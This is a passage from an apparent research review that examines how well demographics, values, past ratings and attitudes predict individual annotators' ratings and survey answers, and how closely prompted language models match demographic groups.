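A general language model's failure to learn from demographics might be a fault of its design. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with DEM-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning a network with several specialised parts. The model combines the text with a learned code for the rater and codes for the rater's demographics. A small gating network then chooses two or three of these parts, and the model predicts the rating from a weighted average of their outputs.

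Xu and colleagues tested it on ratings of offensiveness, politeness, safety and toxicity, and on 589 people's ratings of how doctors communicate with patients. On toxicity, it had a lower average error than every competing model for every demographic group. It was generally the best on offensiveness and the doctors' conversations, but on safety it did worse than a trained Llama model.

Their main results largely measure predictions for people the model has already seen, although they describe the evaluation as a test of how well it handles new texts and unfamiliar raters. They split the data by text, and most raters appeared in both the training and test data for every dataset except toxicity. The share was 92% for offensiveness, 91% for politeness, 87% for the doctors' conversations, 85% for safety and 40% for toxicity.

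Xu and colleagues report separate results for new raters, who all receive the same default code, so the model can tell them apart only by their demographics. This could have been a good test of demographic information, but they average the ratings and predictions for each text before calculating the error and correlation, which removes most of the differences between individuals. They also compare the spread of predicted and actual ratings, but a model can get the spread right while assigning the ratings to the wrong people.

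One of the models compared with DEM-MoE uses the text and a code for each rater but no demographics. It also differs from DEM-MoE in many other ways, so a fairer comparison would remove the demographics from DEM-MoE and leave everything else unchanged. The design seems to matter, because the jury-learning model also receives demographics but did much worse than DEM-MoE on toxicity. Even without rater codes, many people in these data would be recognisable from their characteristics. The 262 offensiveness raters have 177 different combinations of characteristics, and the 589 people who rated doctors have 478.

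In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) tested DiADEM, a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic characteristic. Its training also penalises it for misjudging how much people disagree about an item. On DICES and on VOICED, a dataset about political offence, DiADEM did substantially better than language models used as judges and other neural networks. On DICES, its predictions of how much raters would disagree about each conversation correlated at 0.75 with the actual disagreement.

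That correlation, like the result in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, is about conversations. A model could achieve it by identifying ambiguous conversations, without predicting which people would object to them. The paper's abstract mentions neither a test on new raters nor a comparison with identifiers. In DICES-350, everyone rated every conversation, so splitting the data by conversation would leave no new raters in the test set.

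Shetty and colleagues also report that race and age received the largest weights in both datasets, and conclude that these characteristics drive disagreement the most. The weights show which characteristics the model relied on, but not how much less accurate it would be without them. If the same people are in the training and test data, a characteristic can receive a large weight because it helps the model identify individual raters. Homan and colleagues found that older raters were more lenient, so it is plausible that age does contribute to disagreement, but race and age overlap in DICES-350, which makes their effects hard to separate.

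*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a model that turns all of a rater's characteristics into a point in an abstract space. Training moves the points of raters who often disagree further apart. In data on hate speech, the measured distance for income was about twice that of a random baseline. But each point's position was determined using that same rater's ratings, so the distances are more like the results of a fitted regression than predictions about people the model has not seen.

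Demographics can also improve a prediction without helping the model predict how the rater differs from others. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) separates each prediction into the crowd's typical rating and the individual's departure from it. In one example, about a post targeting Canadians, a model that reasoned explicitly about the rater's demographics correctly predicted that a Canadian would find the post more offensive than most people did. A model that received the same demographics but did not reason explicitly missed this difference. In both cases, the demographics also improved the estimate of the crowd's rating, which does not depend on who the rater is. Such an improvement would raise the overall score even if the model had learned nothing about group differences. According to the paper, explicit reasoning can also rely on stereotypes,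 such as the assumption that women are more sensitive.

*When Does Demographic Information Help* (2026) argues that results conflict because conditions differ. It concludes that demographics help more when there is more training data, when the text is ambiguous, and when the same demographic combinations appear in training and testing. The first two conditions fit the arithmetic above. The third is harder to interpret, because shared combinations also make it easier to recognise individuals unless the two sets have different raters. The paper cites *Beyond Demographics* as evidence that models use frequent combinations better, although that study found the largest gains for unique ones.

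The toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues would allow a much better test than any of these. They come from more than 17,000 people, so a researcher could hold out several thousand and still estimate dozens of demographic effects with little error. The researcher could train the same model with real and with shuffled demographics, then compare the probabilities each version gives to the held-out people's actual answers. The difference would show how much the real demographics improve the predictions.

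## Opinion surveys and language models matched to population groups

In opinion surveys, thousands of people with recorded backgrounds all answer the same carefully worded questions, which is not the case in most rating datasets. Surveys also seem to show that recorded attributes can explain a great deal. In Hu and Collier's comparison, attributes explained about 72% of the variance in the 2012 US presidential vote, far more than in any of the ten sets of ratings.

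The figure for votes comes from 2,728 participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. Hu and Collier suggest that growing polarisation has made Americans' votes easier to predict. But their regression included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and they don't report how much demographics alone explain.

### How well demographics predict votes

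In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Kim and Zilinsky (2022) tested demographics separately, using ANES data from 1952 to 2020. For each survey, they trained models on 80% of the respondents and predicted the answers of the other 20%.

| Information about the voter | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, race, education and income | 63.9% |
| The same, plus religion, church attendance, region, type of area, work, home ownership and marital status | 67.4% |
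| Age, gender, race, education, income and party | Generally 90% or more since 1996 |

The first two figures are averages over all the presidential elections. They come from random forests, which combine many decision trees and can pick up combinations of characteristics, but ordinary logistic regressions did about as well. Some of the 63.9% could be achieved without demographics, because in a landslide year, guessing that everyone voted for the winner is right well over half the time.

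We can convert these accuracies into rough shares of variance by assuming an evenly divided electorate. If all voters were equally predictable, an accuracy of 63.9% would be like Gelman's two states with 64–36 splits in opposite directions. The gap between the states would be 28 points, so demographics would explain about 8% of the variance. If instead 28% of voters were perfectly predictable and the rest were coin tosses, demographics would explain 28%. The actual share is somewhere between 8% and 28%, because some groups, such as Black voters, are much more one-sided than others. By the same conversion, 90% accuracy gives a share between 64% and 80%. Hu and Collier's 72% is in that range, so most of that 72% could come from party and attitudes.

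The accuracy of predicting votes from demographics did not rise significantly over the seven decades. Kim and Zilinsky conclude that demographic groups have not sorted themselves into parties in a way that makes votes more predictable. However, a footnote in their paper reports a significant rise in another measure, the chance that a model gives a random Republican voter a higher probability of voting Republican than it gives a random Democratic voter. It rose by 0.0019 a year, or about 0.13 over the whole period. Accuracy can stay flat despite such an improvement, for the same reason as the F1 score in the experiments with new raters. Demographics may therefore have become more informative about votes, though they remain far less informative than party.

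### Whether party is a demographic

Party affiliation is easy to record and fairly stable, and surveys usually ask about it alongside age and education. Kim and Zilinsky cite a classic 1960 account of voting that compares party loyalty to a car buyer's attachment to a make. On this view, party is a lasting part of people's identity and partly shapes their opinions.

But demographics reveal little about a person's party. The same five characteristics correctly predicted whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican only 63.4% of the time, about as poorly as they predicted votes. Party also largely summarises political opinions. When Kim and Zilinsky added people's positions on the issues to a model that already had demographics and party, accuracy rose by an average of only half a percentage point. How informative party is varies by period, and models that included it never exceeded 85% accuracy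 before the 1992 election.

If people partly choose a group for its opinions, as they do a political party, its members will agree more than the members of a group they were born into. A research brief in the UCLA Anderson Review describes a more extreme case, in which an algorithm sorted people into groups to minimise disagreement within each group. These groups were much more uniform in their values than groups based on identity, as expected given how they were formed.

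Whether party counts as social background or as a political opinion matters when someone claims that social background explains disagreement, but not to a developer who only wants to predict ratings, as long as people are willing to disclose their party. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, political orientation explained much more of the variance in ratings of anti-Black posts than race did. That is good evidence that judgements of such posts are correlated with political opinions, but not much evidence about the effect of age, race or education.

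### Values within and between groups

Votes might be unusual, because there are only two main parties and each has to appeal to many groups. *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2017) examined norms, values and attitudes in general, using surveys from 76 countries. Ethnicity significantly predicted people's answers, but differences between ethnic groups accounted for only a small part of the variation within each country. The paper concludes that ethnic diversity and cultural diversity are unrelated, contrary to what people commonly assume.

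Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, studied American values from 1972 to 2016, dividing the population in eleven ways, including by gender, religion, ethnic origin, income, region and education. They measured each divide with a statistic called F<sub>ST</sub>, which geneticists use to compare populations:

F<sub>ST</sub> = 1 − (chance that two people in the same group differ ÷ chance that any two people differ)

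For a yes-or-no question, F<sub>ST</sub> equals the share of variance explained. The typical divides between American groups were small. In the 2021 version of the study, Desmet and Wacziarg found that the divides by religion and political orientation had grown in recent decades, and that Americans had also become more different from each other as individuals.

These small shares are averages over many questions, so a few questions with large gaps could be hidden among many with none. Each share also covers only one division, and a combination of religion, age and education would explain more than any of them alone. An article about the research in ProMarket, an economics publication, adds that small divides can still have large consequences. Countries with bigger cultural divides between ethnic groups tend to have more civil conflict, fewer public goods and lower incomes, even though the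 ethnic share of the variation is small almost everywhere. Group differences mattered for the same reason when panels chose one chatbot for everyone.

### A person's earlier answers

If a person's background predicts their opinions poorly, their other opinions may predict them better. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) tested this on surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One of its examples compares two Asian women, both political independents. One thinks it essential that gun owners with children keep their guns unloaded, while the other thinks it important but not essential.

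They took 100 people for each of 15 topics and asked GPT-3 to predict each person's answers. The prompt could include up to 16 of the person's other answers on the same topic. In some versions, it included only the eight closest in meaning to the new question.

| Information in the prompt | Answers predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% |
| Eight past opinions | 52% |
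| Demographics and eight past opinions | 53% |
| Ideology and eight past opinions | 53% |
| Demographics, ideology and eight past opinions | 54% |

Each figure has a margin of about one percentage point. Adding eight opinions to demographics and ideology gained 7 points, while adding demographics and ideology to the eight opinions gained only 2. Demographics and ideology together gained 4 points over no information, but that gain could come mostly from politics, because "ideology" here includes party and no version used demographics alone.

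The opinions had an advantage because they were about the same topic as the question, and the researchers picked the most similar ones. Someone's view of gun safety courses is a good guide to their view of gun storage. The experiment doesn't show that a person's opinions about guns would help predict their opinions about privacy or families. It also measures what GPT-3 could do with the information without training, so the result could mean either that demographics contain little useful information or that the model used them poorly.

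Hwang and colleagues also compared people directly, but without a baseline. Pairs with the same demographics had an agreement score of around 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so they often disagreed. To show how much demographics matter, the comparison would also need the score for pairs with different demographics, who would agree too on questions where most Americans give the same answer. Similarly, about 80% of the pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies, but 80% of random pairs would also differ if there were five equally common ideologies. The figure was only 60% for questions about politics, which suggests that ideology does matter there.

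### Comparing models with groups

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used the same surveys to study which people a language model resembles. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys. For each question, it records the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 groups, such as people aged 65 or over, Mormons and Democrats. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer.

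They then compared the model's distribution of answers with a group's. The distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. If a group's answers to a question with four options split 40–30–20–10 and a model's probabilities are 10–20–30–40, the distance is 1, because turning one distribution into the other is equivalent to moving everyone one step. The largest possible distance is 3, when everyone in the group picks the first answer and the model always picks the last. The similarity score for a question is 1 minus the distance divided by this maximum, which here is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The overall score is the average over all questions.

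On most topics, the models were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful, were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people than models without this training. For example, the feedback-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.661 for similarity to very conservative people. The model ada, which had no feedback training, scored highest with moderates (0.822) and lowest with very liberal people (0.791). All the models were a poor match for people who were 65 or older, widowed or Mormon. The pattern also depended on the topic, and even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

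Santurkar and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards particular groups. They either told the model to pretend to be a member of the group or included the membership in the prompt as the answer to an earlier survey question or a biographical question. Most models moved only modestly closer to the group's opinions, and groups that had been poorly represented remained so. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest, but later studies still use the method.

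GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues released in 2023, makes the same kind of comparison between countries. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work and related studies found models' answers were closer to Western values and less varied than people's answers. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular group could also produce stereotypes.

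### What a match leaves out

A model can match a group's average answer and still misrepresent how much its members disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example from the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness, in which four men and four women rated the same angry comment about laws restricting what women can do with their bodies. Two of the men chose the second-lowest point on the five-point scale and two chose the middle. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. The two groups have the same average, but the men roughly agree with each other while the women are split. By the distance measure used for OpinionQA, the groups' similarity is only 0.75. Eight people can't show how men and women differ in general, but groups of any size can have the same average and a different spread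 of answers.

OpinionQA avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions of answers. This showed that text-davinci-003 often gave nearly all its probability to one answer, such as over 99% to approval of Joe Biden. If 80% of a group approve of a president, a model that always approves matches the majority but misrepresents the other 20%.

A model can match every group's distribution of answers perfectly even when the groups explain little of the disagreement between individuals. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men support a policy. A model that reproduced both percentages would get a perfect score for both groups, yet gender would explain only 1% of the variance in who supports the policy. The model could not predict which women were among the 40% who don't. Scores for similarity to groups measure how well a model represents those groups, so they aren't evidence of how much individual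 disagreement the groups account for.

### When prompting can and cannot work

In demographic prompting, a model predicts how a particular kind of person would answer. This can fail because the person's demographics contain little information about the answer, or because the model doesn't use the information they contain. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how much of the variation in people's actual answers the same attributes explain.

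Hu and Collier used 21 questions from the 2012 ANES and 600 respondents. For each question, they compared the share of variance explained by a regression on the recorded attributes with the share explained by a prompted model's predictions. They tested two versions of the profile. With one version, the regression explained 66% of the variance in approval of the president's handling of the economy, 33% for same-sex marriage, and 22% for laws on checking suspects' immigration status. Demographics alone could hardly explain 66% of the variance in approval, so these profiles must have included political attributes.

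Prompting worked better where the regression explained more of the variation in people's answers. The best model, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, explained 81% as much variation as the regression did, without being given anyone's answers. Where the regression explained less than 10%, though, the model's predictions often explained none. Small models did much worse throughout.

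A large model from 2023 could already use a profile reasonably well when the profile was informative. The failures below 10% are harder to interpret. As in the rating regressions, part of the fit is due to chance, about 3% of the variance if the profile needs twenty coefficients, so some of what the models missed was only chance variation. The rest was real but small, and a model would need to know fairly exactly how each group differs to benefit from it.

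Hu and Collier also tried prompting on four of the rating datasets, where attributes explain little, and the results depended on the measure. On the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues, adding the rater's profile reduced the average error of six large models by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the share of variance that their predictions explained fell by about one percentage point. This is probably because the profile moved all of a model's predictions up or down together. Such a shift reduces the error if the model was generally too harsh or too lenient, but it doesn't help tell one rater from another and doesn't affect the share of variance explained.

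On the ratings from Sap and colleagues, adding a rater's profile to the prompt raised the share of variance explained by the basic version of Llama 2 from 17% to 40%. Most of that gain can't have come from knowing who the rater was, because the raters' attributes explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample. The model may have handled the task better with a longer prompt.

### Simulated survey samples

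Some researchers use demographic prompting to replace survey respondents, a method known as silicon sampling. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated the 5,441 respondents of the 2020 ANES with three models, including GPT-4.1-mini. The simulation specified each person's race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, political interest and frequency of discussing politics. The models then answered ten questions on subjects such as gun regulation, refugees and health insurance.

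The profile affected the models' answers mainly through party and ideology. This fits Kim and Zilinsky's results for real voters, where party was much more informative than demographics. But the models could also be underusing race, age and gender. Distinguishing between these explanations would require removing the same attributes from a regression on the real respondents' answers. The choice of questions also matters, since most of them strongly divide the political left and right.

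Chapala and colleagues drew each characteristic separately, so a simulated person could have a combination that is rare in reality, such as being a very conservative Democrat who never attends church. An earlier study they cite found that this method reproduced the overall distribution of answers better than copying the real combinations. Since a sample that includes implausible people can still have realistic totals, the totals are a weak test of whether the model accurately represents how any particular kind of person thinks. Chapala and colleagues do not claim that a single profile predicts a real person's answer.

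The study's main experiment shows one way the model itself can cause errors. Models tend to give socially approved answers to sensitive questions, whoever they are supposed to be. Asking what "this respondent" would think, with more neutral wording, brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the real one for two of the three models. The profiles were no more informative than before, so the original gap was partly due to how the models responded to the question. But most of these improvements might not carry over to other questions. Third-person wording alone had a more reliable effect, though only on both of the study's measures for the smallest model and on one measure for GPT-4.1-mini.

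### How opinions fit together

People's opinions on different questions are correlated. Those who consider religion important, for example, may also tend to value obedience in children. A simulated population could have the right percentages for both questions but miss the correlation between them. Williams and colleagues tested for such correlations using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, and people from Germany, the US, Latin America and the Middle East.

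Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making a model resemble a group. The first describes the group in a prompt to phi-3, a small model. The second uses OpinionGPT, which has a separate add-on for each group, trained on what the group's members wrote on Reddit forums, such as one where people ask Germans questions. The researchers then calculated each group's average answer to every survey question and how strongly the averages for each pair of questions correlated across groups.

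OpinionGPT matched people's answers to individual questions more closely than prompting did, but prompting was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions. Neither came close to the correlations in people's answers. A model can therefore do well on single questions without reproducing how the answers are related, though the study used phi-3, which is too small to represent what current models can do.

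These correlations are between group averages, so they don't show whether individuals who hold one opinion tend to hold another. If religious countries also value obedience more, the two averages will be correlated across countries, even if the two opinions are unrelated within each country. Each correlation also uses only ten groups, which overlap. A test of within-group patterns would compare individual respondents' answers, and a model would have to produce a separate set of answers for each simulated person.

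Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested whether models reproduce the size of the differences between groups on OpinionQA, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and the appeal of websites. If two groups disagree strongly, the same model prompted to represent each of them should also give different answers. The human groups did disagree, but the correlation between human and simulated disagreement was weak or negative on all three. For GPT-4o it was −0.37 on websites, so the groups that differed more in reality tended to differ less in the simulation.

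In a marketing task, more detailed profiles led to worse predictions of people's behaviour. Predictions based on detailed customer profiles written by experts were correct 50.7% of the time, compared with 61.8% for profiles with only age and gender. Adding details also made a model's internal representations of different people more alike, which is consistent with the poor predictions but doesn't necessarily make the model's answers more alike.

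### Moving every rating in the same direction

In a September 2026 study, Occhipinti and colleagues examined this question for ratings. They gave 23 open-weight models texts from three of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined, in which people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were. Each model rated the texts first without a profile, then with profiles containing one or two characteristics, such as "woman" or "Black woman". The researchers compared the models' probabilities with the real distribution of ratings in each group.

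Without a profile, every model trained to follow instructions was closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. Adding a profile made little difference to these models on average, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. On offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black rater lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, and the loss for Black women was 0.087. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, generally moved closer to every group when given a profile.

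Occhipinti and colleagues attribute both results to a general shift in the ratings. Instruction-trained models tended to rate comments as more offensive when given a profile, almost regardless of whose it was. This usually took them further from people's ratings, so the similarity fell. On politeness, the models' ratings without profiles were too low, averaging 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for people. Profiles raised these ratings too, which improved the similarity. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from other raters.

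If every profile pushes the ratings in the same direction, comparing two profiles removes the common part of the push. What remains is the difference that the model makes between groups. The published averages give these differences on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Difference in average rating | Real raters | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
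| Offensiveness, Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
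| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The instruction-trained models get the direction of the difference right in six of the nine comparisons and the base models in five, which is about what guessing would give. The largest real difference, between Black and White raters on offensiveness, is also the largest in both kinds of model, and the base models get its size almost exactly right. The models may have learned something about this widely discussed difference but little about how groups differ in judging emails.

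The differences between groups of human raters are themselves uncertain. Occhipinti and colleagues say that the Black profile exaggerates the group's departure from the average by about half, with a shift of 0.080 instead of 0.052. That apparent exaggeration is smaller than the standard error for Black raters in the POPQUORN regression with rater intercepts, which was 0.16 points on the five-point scale, or 0.04 on the scale used for these shifts. The result for women is more convincing, because there were many more women than Black raters. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as men did, but the models predicted that they would be more easily offended.

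Correcting these errors would make the models fairer to the groups but would do little to improve predictions about individuals. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale and one rater in eight is Black, a gap of 0.070 between Black raters and everyone else explains about 0.6% of the variance. Even a model that reproduced this average gap perfectly could not predict which Black raters found a given comment offensive.

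## Values, attitudes and past ratings compared with demographics

If people with the same demographics disagree for lasting reasons, something else about them should predict their ratings better, perhaps their past ratings, a description of their values, or their answers to an attitude questionnaire. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares past ratings, values and demographics by measuring how much each improves a model's predictions for held-out raters.

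### Usable information

They call this improvement usable information. For every rating the model has to predict, its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the answer the person actually chose. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 60% gives 0.51. Then:

usable information = H(rating | item) − H(rating | item, rater information)

H is the average loss, in nats, of the best model of a given kind when it has either the item alone or the item and information about the rater. When H falls by 0.1 nats, the probability of the actual answer typically rises by about a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%. Unlike the F1 score, H reflects better probabilities even when the model's top prediction stays the same.

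Sorensen and colleagues trained Google's open-weight, 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 on the ratings of half the people in a dataset and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with five random splits and trained a separate copy for each kind of rater information. They also set aside some of each person's ratings to describe that person and used the model to predict the rest.

The model could be given either up to 32 of the set-aside ratings (up to 16 in DICES and 8 in the two smallest datasets) or a value profile. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote each profile from the set-aside ratings, listing values and beliefs that might explain them.

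### What each kind of information was worth

| Dataset | Raters | Loss with no rater information | Gain from all recorded attributes | Gain from value profile | Gain from example ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (one survey) | 10,000 | 0.987 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 864 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| DICES (990 conversations) | 160 | 0.668 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
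| ValuePrism (moral judgements) | 4,500 | 0.852 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 |
| Habermas (UK opinions) | 259 | 1.838 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| PRISM (chatbot preferences) | 1,400 | 0.684 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 |

In the four datasets with more than 30,000 ratings, example ratings were the most informative, and value profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the information in those examples. The 94% comes from ValuePrism, where each "rater" is a value, right or duty rather than a person, and the dataset records how it bears on various actions.

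Demographics were the least useful information for predicting ratings in every dataset that included them, except OpinionQA and possibly PRISM. They barely improved predictions of toxicity and safety ratings. In DICES, the model typically gave the actual verdict a probability of 51% when it had no information about the rater. Adding demographics left this at 51%, while a value profile raised it to 55% and 16 past ratings raised it to 57%. Even a single past rating improved the prediction by 0.025 nats, far more than the rater's gender, age, race, education and location combined.

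Sorensen and colleagues warn that the results for PRISM and Habermas are noisy. Both datasets have fewer than 10,000 ratings, so the model may not have learned enough from them, and the test sets are small. In PRISM, the profiles seem to contain more than twice as much usable information as the example ratings, but the margins of error are almost as large as the difference. PRISM's recorded attributes also include what people said they wanted from a chatbot, so even a precise figure would not measure demographics alone.

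### Political affiliation in OpinionQA

OpinionQA is the one large dataset in which recorded attributes did better than value profiles. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this to political affiliation, and their results for single attributes support them:

| Attribute | Usable information (nats) |
|---|---|
| Political ideology | 0.091 |
| Political party | 0.069 |
| Religion | 0.022 |
| Religious attendance | 0.016 |
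| Race | 0.004 |
| Marital status | 0.004 |
| Sex | 0.002 |
| Education | 0.002 |
| Income | 0.002 |
| Region | 0.000 |
| Citizenship | 0.000 |

The seven attributes that concern neither politics nor religion add up to 0.014 nats. A model given a set of attributes labelled "identity", probably these seven, gained 0.015 nats. That is about a tenth of what it gained from example answers, and less than the 0.023 nats from a single past answer. So OpinionQA is an exception only if party and ideology count as demographics. However, age was not recorded and could have added something.

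In the experiments on held-out raters, most datasets had too few people for a model to learn what demographics imply. Here the model trained on about 5,000 people, which should be plenty, but demographics in the narrow sense still contributed little.

### How fair the comparison is

A value profile has a large advantage over demographics because it comes from the person's own answers to the same kind of question. One DICES profile includes the phrases "high tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "narrow definition of toxicity", which mostly describe in words how lenient the rater is. The profile gives the model information about u(i), the stable rater effect in the sum from the first section, which demographics by definition cannot do. It may reveal little about values that would also show in the person's politics or friendships.

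The predictions follow the wording of the profiles. When Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions for the same item, it matched each profile to its predictions correctly 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. But even a clear and useful profile may not be a true account of why someone gave their ratings, because, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, several different sets of values could produce the same few answers.

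The share of information that profiles keep is also less certain than it looks. Gemini could use all of a person's set-aside ratings to write a profile, whereas the prediction model was given at most 32 of them directly. Raters in DICES have about 400 ratings each, so a profile often summarised far more than the 16 examples it was compared with. The quality of the summary also matters. When smaller models wrote the profiles for DICES, predictions were worse than with no information about the rater.

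A developer can know a rater's demographics before the rater has rated anything, which is a practical advantage. The measured gains from demographics are also probably too low for the smaller datasets. In the toxicity data, knowing how important religion was to the rater added 0.010 nats of usable information, but knowing all 18 attributes added only 0.003. The best possible model would do at least as well with all 18, since it could ignore the others, so the trained models evidently fell short of it. This is unsurprising with about 430 raters in training for toxicity and 80 for DICES. Past ratings should be less affected, since a model can learn from a few raters that people who were strict before will probably be strict again. Even so, the 0.010 nats from the importance of religion is only an eighth of what the example ratings added.

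Sorensen and colleagues also combined value profiles with demographic attributes, and report that the combination was generally the best. Its advantage was clearest in OpinionQA, where it gained 0.158 nats, compared with 0.117 for profiles alone and 0.128 for attributes alone. The separate gains add up to 0.245, so roughly three-quarters of what the profiles contributed was also in the attributes. This fits their finding that clusters of these profiles largely separated liberals from conservatives. The combination also did best in Habermas, with 0.053 nats, but adding attributes to profiles made no difference or was slightly harmful for toxicity, safety and PRISM. None of these tests combined attributes with example ratings, so they don't show whether demographics add anything once a model has read 32 of someone's answers.

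### Personas and past choices between chatbot responses

A second comparison covers chatbot preferences, where the results above are noisiest. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM to predict which of two responses a person preferred. Its method uses a language model to suggest why the person made earlier choices, keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions, and turns them into a short description of the person, called a persona. It can also add some of the person's earlier choices to the prompt as examples.

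The test favoured individual differences. Ryan and colleagues kept only people whose questions seemed suited to personalisation, and pairs of responses on which five language-model judges tended to disagree. These are the results for 378 people, using three sizes of Llama without further training:

| Information in the prompt | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
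| Demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Persona | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Example choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and example choices | 51.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

Each figure has a margin of about 1.2 points, and guessing would be right half the time. Ryan and colleagues conclude that past interactions are more useful than demographics. This holds for example choices used with the largest model, where they beat demographics by 3.9 points. With the smallest model, demographics did better than every version of the method. Personas alone beat demographics only once, by less than a point, when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote them using instructions refined with the largest model. With the largest model, a persona alone did no better than no information, so the written summary lost most of what made the choices informative.

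The personas may have been too generic. PRISM's raters had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each persona matched what the rater wrote. Personas from the largest model matched their own rater's statement 56% of the time and a random other rater's statement 46 to 47% of the time.

All of these differences are small compared with the effect of learning what people in general prefer. A model that Ryan and colleagues trained on everyone's choices, with no information about the individual, was right 62 to 64% of the time. Adding personas raised or lowered this by about one percentage point at most. In PRISM-X, too, most of the improvement came from pooled preferences, and personal information added little.

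### Attitudes measured with a questionnaire

A questionnaire asks about raters' attitudes without asking them to rate the items, so it avoids the circularity of value profiles. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, raters' scores for racist beliefs explained far more of the variance in their ratings of anti-Black posts than their race did.

In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to sexism. They recruited 43 crowdworkers in the UK to label 1,600 social media texts, with up to 23 labels per text. The workers also completed three short questionnaires, which measured right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for tradition and conformity), social dominance orientation (approval of hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism (which includes the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair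 disadvantage).

The regression had an intercept for each rater and compared people with high and low scores to those with moderate ones:

| Rater | Odds ratio for labelling a text as sexist | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | 13.6 | 0.039 |
| Very high authoritarianism | 2.1 | 0.82 |
| High social dominance | 0.18 | 0.039 |
| High neosexism | 0.21 | 0.039 |
| Male, compared with female | 3.2 | 0.073 |

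Jiang and colleagues conclude that attitudes, not gender, predict the labels. They suggest that people who hold hostile sexist beliefs are less likely to notice sexism that matches those beliefs. The results for social dominance and neosexism fit this explanation and resemble those of Sap and colleagues on racist beliefs.

The contrast with gender is much weaker than the conclusion implies. An odds ratio of 3.2 is large, and p-values of 0.039 and 0.073 are not far apart. The regression has eight coefficients and only 42 people, so all the estimates are very imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for high authoritarianism runs from about 2 to 89. Oddly, very high authoritarianism had no clear effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge both the small sample and this inconsistency.

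They also tested whether descriptions of the raters help language models predict individual labels. A short description raised the F1 score of Flan-T5, the best model without descriptions, from 63.8 to 65.8, a gain about the size of the margin of error. It lowered Mistral's score from 59.2 to 52.6, but a description combined with two example texts raised it to 67.4. The descriptions contained both demographics and attitudes, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

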